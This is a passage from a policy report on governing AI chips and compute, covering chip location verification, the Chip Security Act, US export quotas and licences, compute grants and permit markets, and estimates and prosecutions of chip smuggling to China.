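- inspectors visit the site and look at the chips
- the owner mails chips in for inspection
- the owner shows the chips to inspectors by video
- inventory software reports which chips are installed
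- the chip or its connection reveals its location, through GPS satellites, the layout of the networks around it, or ping times

In an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explains that only two methods of tracking AI chips, physical inspections and ping-based checks, met all four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. GPS, for example, is much more precise than timing a signal but easier to falsify, according to IAPS.

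The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods on cost. In every one, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The result did not depend on one favourable set of assumptions, but it comes from a model. No regulator has yet run ping-based checks on a large number of chips whose owners were trying to deceive it.

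CSET is cautious about the benefits of location verification. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and thinks the method's shortcomings have had too little attention, but expects it to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added expense would deter. CSET would let companies choose any method that met the four criteria during a trial period, after which BIS would decide which to require. It also wants a certified third party to run the landmarks, so that chip designers would not be checking their own customers.

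### How many chips would inspectors have to see?

Inspections can be cheap if the registry lets inspectors choose chips at random. If a fraction *p* of the chips on a company's list are missing, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen chips is missing is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a company has 10,000 registered chips and has secretly sold 100 of them, or 1%. Inspectors who asked to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 5% were missing, a sample of about 60 would give the same chance. For a given percentage missing, the sample needed hardly depends on how many chips the company has, so checking 100,000 chips takes little more work than checking 10,000.

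The calculation assumes that the company cannot prepare. If it knows the date, it can borrow chips or bring back the missing ones. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at very short notice. Inspectors would also have to read an identifier on each chip that the company could not fake, since a printed serial number is easy to copy.

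Random sampling also finds only missing chips. Inspectors would have to count everything in the building to find extra chips that never had an entry. The whois tests were similarly limited to blocks that the registries had listed and that answered.

### Proving which chip answered

A ping-based check proves that something near the landmark holds the chip's secret key. If the key left the chip, another device could answer in the chip's place, and the reply time would reflect that device's location. The check therefore depends on how well the chip protects the key from an owner with physical access and plenty of time.

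Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by the physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. The method would have to work on hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, where two are more likely to look alike, and keep working as chips age.

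Ansari suggests that chips should show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is a more modest standard than making tampering impossible. If an owner can open a chip only by leaving visible damage, an inspector who later finds the damage knows whom to question. A registry that relies mostly on pings would therefore still need inspections.

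### Could the record include what a chip has done?

Enforcing a treaty that limits training would require knowing how chips are used as well as where they are. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, its memory use and the data it exchanges with other chips. Using these counters would be the cheapest way to start, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for finding faults and software can access them.

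Other designs add new hardware. James Petrie has proposed security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, spread across the chip, that reduce a usage allowance with every authorised calculation. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A second design puts one supervising processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof case. This is easier to protect, but its security depends on a single part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

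Neither design has a working prototype. Research that Ansari cites found that software in the data centre can already tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Overall, Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaty planners need most are the least mature. Cooperative cloud companies could supply usage records much sooner, but they are also the companies that least need checking.

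### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia already runs something close to a partial chip registry. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

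The company has power that a regulator would take years to acquire, because a neocloud that refuses to use Nvidia's tool may have trouble buying its next chips. But Nvidia gave no start date, list of models or penalty for refusing. According to a Tech Times article summarised by Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports from the chips, which Nvidia supports only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Tech Times also warned that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

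Nvidia also has a reason not to check too closely, because it loses sales when it cuts off a customer. ARIN's staff lost nothing by refusing Golestan's companies. CSET's idea of having an independent operator run the landmarks would reduce this conflict of interest while keeping the chip designer in the system.

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it covered chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

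The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. This version defines a security mechanism broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would choose among these options and have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible at the time. The rule would cover chips exported from the United States, re-exported from another country, or transferred between holders within a foreign country.

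The bill would require exporters to make diversion detectable, and to do that they would need records of each chip's intended location. But it does not create a registry. Each exporter could keep its own records, so a chip designer might know about its own chips while nobody had records of the whole market.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits and that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version. The Commerce Department could fix both problems by inspecting without notice and moving faster. A year is probably enough for a first version. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that officials could put in place in about that time.

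Chip companies opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reported his account. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Although Foster supports the bill, his account became easier to believe two weeks later, when Nvidia decided to require its own location tool.

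Even a feasible way to locate chips may not show officials who is using them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece published soon after the bill appeared, gives the example of a chip in Singapore. It might run cloud services for an American company, or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. The article is right about this, and a registry would need separate records of cloud customers to tell the two apart. Its argument that tracking cannot work at scale is less convincing because it predates CSET's cost study and Nvidia's tool.

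Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that American lawmakers were moving to put three China-focused export measures into the annual defence bill. This gave the measures a much better chance of passing than they would have had alone, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and that they expected to publish the text within days. It is still unclear whether the final wording keeps the committee's broad choice of methods or requires pings.

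### Chips that are already abroad

Chips sold before any law takes effect resemble legacy internet addresses, whose holders never signed a contract. According to Tavenner's interview, smugglers have already diverted hundreds of thousands of these chips, and the current holders are unlikely to register them voluntarily. Many older models also lack the hardware to produce signed reports.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would gradually bring some honest holders of older chips under its rules. It covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an older chip could come under the rules when its owner sold it, just as ARIN puts legacy addresses under contract when a buyer takes them over. If the chip cannot sign a reply, the new owner might have to accept on-site audits. An owner who never sold would stay outside the rules, as some holders of legacy addresses have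 for almost thirty years, but the chips would matter less each year as faster ones replaced them.

### Training across many small sites

Training a leading AI model usually takes thousands of chips in one place, linked by very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally, so the groups can be far apart and use ordinary internet connections. If each group stays below the size at which owners must register, a developer could in principle train a large model without registering anything.

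Rahman simulated this under the strictest rule he could find, Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s per site. He assumed slow connections and a two-year time limit. The table gives the cheapest way to reach each of three thresholds for the total number of calculations used in training. The last column shows how much computing in a single data centre would produce an equally good model.

| Training threshold | Where it comes from | Unregistered sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one data centre |
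|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Many companies could afford to cross the lower thresholds, which is a serious problem for the proposed treaty. The method becomes very wasteful at the top end, where the third row costs about 120 times as much as the second but provides only about three times the equivalent computing power. The $3.8 billion would buy roughly the training compute that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023. A secret project of 4,706 sites would also need many staff, any of whom could report it.

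These losses could shrink. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments on smaller models and mostly assumes that performance gets worse at larger scales. Google and others are still improving the methods, and sites with better connections or more chips would waste less.

Rahman wants owners to register clusters by total memory as well as computing power, because memory limits the size of the model a site can train. He also recommends whistleblowing, forensic accounting and chip tracking. A registry of individual chips, unlike one of clusters, has no minimum size, so it would include all 34 sites in the second row. An owner could still register each one under a different company's name, as Golestan did with his applications to ARIN.

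### Who would see the location data?

A ping reveals roughly where a customer keeps expensive equipment, and repeated pings reveal when it moves. Companies may accept this more readily if the government does not see the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

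The group rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for police to read messages. A location check does not read a customer's work and need not be able to switch the chip off. It does require the chip to answer messages from outside, which some owners will see as a security risk. Chips in a data centre with no internet connection could not answer, so the site would need inspections.

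Leaving the data with companies also weakens the checks on them. If an exporter decided its evidence was not quite credible, no outsider could correct it. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see Fleet Intelligence data outside audits. If BIS could check a random sample of Nvidia's records against its own pings, it could estimate the error rate without receiving live location data on every customer.

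## Who decides today who gets scarce AI compute?

Chip sellers and governments already decide who gets AI compute, and some of their tests resemble the ones internet address registries use. Nvidia considers whether a customer's data centre is ready for the chips. The US government tried to set quotas for most countries, abandoned the plan, and now requires licences for sales to China and several other countries. Researchers and start-ups can also apply for time on publicly funded machines.

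### How sellers choose among customers

Demand was still rising fast in late 2026. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, 110% more than a year earlier. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put the company's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that a backlog of demand for newer chips would make up for lost sales to China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

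A chip seller with more orders than it can fill can raise its price until enough buyers drop out, or it can choose which buyers to supply. Nvidia does at least some choosing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no reason to allocate them to a data centre that was not ready.

Nvidia's readiness check works much like the registries' needs test. A customer that ordered early to secure a place in the queue, but has no building or power supply, would have to wait. The registries' rule on immediate use had the same effect. Like that rule, the check favours established companies, because a large cloud company usually has buildings and power contracts already, while a start-up may need a promise of chips before anyone will lend it money for a building.

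Unlike the registries, though, Nvidia has not published its thresholds. A customer that thinks Nvidia has treated it unfairly has nobody to appeal to, and can only wait, rent chips or buy from a competitor. Nvidia has also invested in some of the companies that want its chips, such as CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and competes with other cloud companies for them. Buyers can rent out their chips or, within the limits of export law, resell them.

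Cloud companies also ration compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft limit how many AI chips each account may run at once, and customers who want more have to ask. This resembles the registries' slow-start procedure for new internet providers. The largest customers avoid the problem by reserving capacity under multi-year contracts, and everyone else shares the rest.

### A quota for every country

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers and small orders. Its stated aim was to have companies build the large clusters that train the most advanced models in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

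BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The table converts the main limits into H100s. The limits come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

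| Buyer | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s | Counts against the country's quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies | None | Unlimited | These countries had no quota |
| Any buyer placing small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year | No |
| All other buyers in a country together, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | Yes |
| The same buyers, if their government signed an agreement with the US | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Yes |
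| A company with "National Verified End User" status | Separate allowance | 320,000 over two years | No |

Most countries outside the group of allies got the same quota, whatever their size. India would have had the same quota as Switzerland, which has less than a hundredth of its population. IANA had similarly given each registry one of its last five /8s, regardless of demand. China and other countries under a US arms embargo got no quota, and BIS would normally have refused a licence to sell there.

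Under a quota, BIS would not have had to compare applicants with one another. According to National Law Review, officials would have presumed approval until a country's buyers had used up the 790 million, and refusal after that. Applicants would have had good reason to hurry. BIS also planned a dashboard, described in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, showing how much of each quota it had licensed, so buyers could have tracked how much remained.

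A company could escape the quota by becoming a verified user, which meant meeting American standards on cybersecurity, the supply chain, staff and ownership. It was then allowed 320,000 chips, more than six times the quota of its whole country. BIS wanted evidence of security and trust rather than need, so a company that needed few chips could qualify as easily as one that needed many.

### The small-order exception

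BIS exempted small orders mainly to help universities, hospitals and research organisations. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, sets a limit of 26.9 million TPP a year for each end user. A buyer could not use the exception to buy through a distributor or to pass chips to another organisation in the same country. It had to sign a certificate that it had not already received its yearly amount, and tell BIS when it reached the limit.

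The exception would have been generous if enough organisations had used it. Ten buyers who each took the full amount in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have received

10 × 3 × 26.9 million = 807 million TPP

That is slightly more than the entire quota for their country, and none of it would have counted toward it. An owner with ten companies might have tried to sign ten certificates, much as some RIPE NCC members opened dozens of accounts. BIS would have had the certificates as evidence, as ARIN later had Golestan's notarised statements, but a certificate does not prove that two buyers have different owners.

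Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that chips below BIS's performance threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either, so a buyer could have added any number of them. A quota measured in TPP also tightens over time. BIS wrote that leading developers increase the scale of their largest models by several multiples each year, so an amount that seemed large in 2025 might have trained only a modest model by 2027.

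### Withdrawn before anyone had to comply

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. That month, after protests from the industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At first, it only instructed enforcement staff not to apply it. As Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* explained, the regulations themselves had not changed, and BIS gave no date for a replacement.

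BIS removed most of the rule 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the meantime, the law firm reports, exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. The quotas never restricted a sale, so nobody knows whether buyers would have rushed or split their orders, or turned to other suppliers.

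### Selling the H200 to China

The Trump administration chose to judge each sale separately. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for Chinese buyers to get the H200, a Nvidia chip one generation older than Blackwell. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such licences. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application if the chip's TPP was below 21,000, its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter certified several things:

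- American customers would not wait longer for their orders because of the sale.
- The sale would not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau would stay at or below 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
- The recipient would screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users.
- An independent American laboratory would test a sample of each shipment.

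The exporter also had to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS said it would routinely check the certificates by any method it thought appropriate, a freedom the address registries had also given themselves.

The first three conditions protect American buyers' place in the queue. A Chinese company could badly need the chips and still lose out because an American company wanted them. BIS therefore compared the applicant with other customers, which the registries never did in their need test.

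IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the 50% cap would allow about 890,000 chips, including AMD's equivalent, based on American sales of a little under two million the year before. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate of just under a million, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were likely to make that year. The cap rises only when American customers buy more of the same product, so it stops rising as they move to newer chips.

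Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States for testing, where the government collected a 25% tariff. The tariff works like a levy on each sale, something the address registries never tried. Tang and Tran doubt that officials can check the other promises once the chips are in China, because the recipient can move them and shell companies can hide who benefits. BIS kept its presumption of refusal for resales within China, so in principle the first recipient could not pass its chips on.

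### Two gatekeepers and an unused cap

Chinese buyers needed permission from Beijing as well, which approved some imports, reportedly on condition that the buyer also purchase Chinese-made chips. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese government was considering allowing Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to import 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested. A month later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

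Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, and stopped shipping them in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, the quarter's sales would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the estimated cap.

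The cap therefore had little or no effect. Beijing was refusing most deliveries before Nvidia withdrew. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. One government's limit on a resource can become irrelevant when another government controls the same shipments. The regional internet registries rarely faced this problem because each had its own region.

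The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. Under US export regulations, an exporter can appeal a refusal to the under secretary, so the same official can influence the first decision and hear the appeal. Appeals in the address registry system were more independent because they went to a higher registry.

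### Licences for five more countries and for remote users

In November 2026 BIS issued a new rule that requires exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the sale. The rule sets no country quotas. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason for requiring licences. A Malaysian cloud company and an American competitor building next door therefore face different rules, even if their needs and security are the same.

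The new rule also covers renting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. That is about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

BIS counts data centres together if they are linked and share work. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Without one, they risk losing access to future chips. This penalty relies on the fear of losing supply, which also once made internet providers report their customers.

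Experts consulted by Tang and Tran noted that if a developer could split its work across ten clusters, officials might have to set a threshold like this ten times lower to catch it. Here that would mean about 76 H100s. Cloud companies would then have to watch many more ordinary customers and compare their accounts for signs of coordination, which would somewhat reduce those customers' privacy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The rule has been in force since 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Internet address policies, by contrast,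 usually took effect only after months of open debate among the people they would bind.

### Computing time for researchers

Governments also give computing time away or subsidise it. These programmes resemble the old need test more than export licences do, because applicants describe a project and ask for enough time to carry it out.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, using computing contributed by federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers at American institutions submit proposals justifying the amount of computing they want. The foundation and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in May 2024. Britain runs a similar scheme, the AI Research Resource, whose largest machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

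EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, adjusts its review to the size of the request. In 2025, companies could apply for up to 5,000 chip-hours as beginners or up to 50,000 (about 70 chips running for a month) through a fast route. Experts judged larger requests more closely on their quality and likely impact. Light checks on small requests save reviewers' time, and ARIN similarly gives a newcomer a /24 without a forecast. But they also give applicants a reason to split a large project into small ones.

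India charges users a subsidised price for compute. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, pays private cloud companies to charge start-ups, academics and public bodies less. By 2025 it had more than 38,000 chips available, at an average of about 65 rupees an hour. At that price, running one chip continuously for 30 days would cost 46,800 rupees, or roughly $550. Even a subsidised price gives applicants some reason not to ask for more than they need, whereas the fees charged by internet address registries were too low to do that.

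Grants of computing time are harder to hoard than internet addresses. Unused hours cannot be saved, and a grant ends with the project, so a researcher cannot hold one for years and sell it when the price rises. The operator logs how much time each project uses, so reviewers can check that record when the researcher applies again. Exaggerated requests still do harm, because the operator may turn away another project to keep capacity free for them. Reviewers also tend to know more about a proposal's quality than about how much computing it will need.

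The table compares the schemes with the registries' need test.

| Scheme | Who judges | On what evidence | Later checks | Can the holder pass on its share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registries' need test | Registry staff | Network plan and count of machines | Use of the last block, when the holder asks for more | At first only through a merger; later by approved sale |
| Nvidia's allocation | Nvidia | Whether the data centre is ready | Location software for some customers | Yes, within export law |
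| Diffusion Rule quotas, never enforced | BIS | Destination, quantity and security | Public totals for each country | Only with permission |
| H200 licences | BIS and other agencies | Exporter's certificate and laboratory test | BIS checks, which are difficult inside China | BIS presumes refusal |
| Public computing grants | Programme staff and expert reviewers | Description of the project | Logs of the time used | No, the time is for the approved project |

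### Permits that companies could trade

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Joel Christoph proposes letting companies trade permits for AI computing power, much as companies in the EU's carbon market trade a limited number of rights to emit. A regulator would decide which training runs are risky enough to count, cap the total computing power available for them in a given period, and auction permits. A developer would need enough permits for each run and could sell any left over.

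The number of permits would also depend on safety. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier, lower for strong safeguards and higher for weak ones. Suppose a permit covers 10²⁴ calculations and a developer plans a run of 10²⁶:

| Multiplier | Permits needed | Cost at $100,000 a permit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | $8 million |
| 1.0 | 100 | $10 million |
| 1.5 | 150 | $15 million |

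In this invented example, better safeguards would save a developer up to $7 million on one run. Christoph argues that safety spending would then pay for itself instead of depending on goodwill. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and auction revenue could fund auditors and computing facilities in poorer countries.

A market in permits could choose between two qualified applicants, which Mueller thought a need test could not do. But setting the multiplier requires the kind of judgement that a market is supposed to avoid. Evaluators would grant discounts worth millions of dollars, and developers would look for lenient evaluators. BIS tried to prevent a similar problem by requiring that the laboratories testing H200s have no financial interest in the sale. A permit system would also need an appeals process for multipliers, which Christoph does not describe.

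Christoph acknowledges several other difficulties. Unlike carbon emissions, computing power is not itself harmful, so a careful developer and a reckless one could use the same amount. Regulators would have to define which runs count and stop developers from splitting them up, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on private companies. When Europe's carbon market began, regulators issued too many permits and the price collapsed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47% since 2005.

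A compute cap would be harder to adjust than a carbon cap. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage every year, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models each year, and the regulator would have to guess how fast to lower it.

Trading also encourages hoarding. The richest laboratories could buy more permits than they needed, either as insurance or to keep them from a competitor. Making permits expire at the end of each period, as unused computing time does, would discourage anyone from storing them for years, but a few months might be long enough to delay a rival. The regulator would need to record who held each permit and which companies had the same owner.

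## How do AI chips and computing time reach buyers the rules exclude?

Chinese companies barred from buying advanced American chips get them from smugglers or rent chips in other countries. Smuggling breaks US law, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026. Officials have trouble tracking both because the records they see usually name the company that bought a chip, which may not be the one using it.

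### How many chips smugglers have moved

In an interview, Tavenner cites an unattributed estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. The best match is the estimate of 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, arrived at a figure of 452,000 H100 equivalents. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so one newer chip can count as several.

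Both estimates build on work by Grunewald and Fist, two of the earliest advocates of a chip registry. In a CNAS report (2025), they estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but thought the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets. The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the totals.

| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
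|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) |
| H100 equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000 H100 equivalents.

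The second method starts with sellers inside China, where it is legal to sell chips that the United States restricts. Reporters had found 70 to 100 distributors, some with a few dozen chips and others handling orders for thousands. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume of each, then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000.

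The blended estimate of about 660,000 would be a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use some of the same press reports. In the first method, two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89% of the alleged total. Epoch AI says it can't tell from the evidence whether investigators have found 10% of the trade or 80%.

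Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

Shipments whose records name the chips are much rarer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers.

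### Why each resale is another opportunity

Feldgoise told Tavenner that each transaction between a chip's designer and its final user creates an opportunity for smuggling. The designer may check its own customer carefully, but it has to rely on that customer to check the next one. If 1% of buyers at each step were willing to divert chips, a chip sold once would have a 1% chance of reaching such a buyer, and a chip sold four times would have a nearly 4% chance. Most of these sales also happen outside the United States, where American investigators have less power.

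Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler who buys servers for $1 million and can sell them in China for $1.5 million loses money only if officials seize more than a third of the shipments. At a resale price of $2 million, officials would have to seize more than half.

Investigators rarely stop enough shipments for seizures alone to deter smugglers. When they catch a repeat offender, they often learn about earlier shipments that have already arrived. Deterrence therefore has to come largely from the threat of prison and from chip designers refusing to supply the buyer again.

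### What prosecutors allege

The largest American case began in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Super Micro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

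The front company's purchases totaled $2.5 billion, but prosecutors have not said that all of them reached China. They put diversions between late April and mid-May 2025 at $510 million or more. In its model, Epoch AI assumes total diversions of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

The indictment also alleges that the group deceived inspectors by placing thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer, whose compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a US Commerce Department inspection that December, the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas. The replicas could not have passed a location check that required a working chip.

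Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while the Taiwan manager remains at large (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

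In a second case, the Department of Justice accuses the owner of a small technology company of smuggling with false paperwork and shipments through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). The FBI alleges he sold to the Chinese government. He has not been tried.

In the third case, the Department of Justice accuses four people in Florida and elsewhere of conspiring to export Nvidia chips (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors say the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal. Janford served much the same purpose as the companies Golestan invented to get addresses from ARIN, although it was a registered business.

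In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly reached China. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. If chip designers ran a registry, they would have to guard against misconduct by their own staff, which AFRINIC failed to do.

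Some of the shipments in these cases were hard to stop because their stated destinations were lawful. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not then require a licence, so paperwork naming either country could look valid when the goods left the United States. Since 19 November 2026, these exports have required a licence unless the buyer qualifies as an American company.

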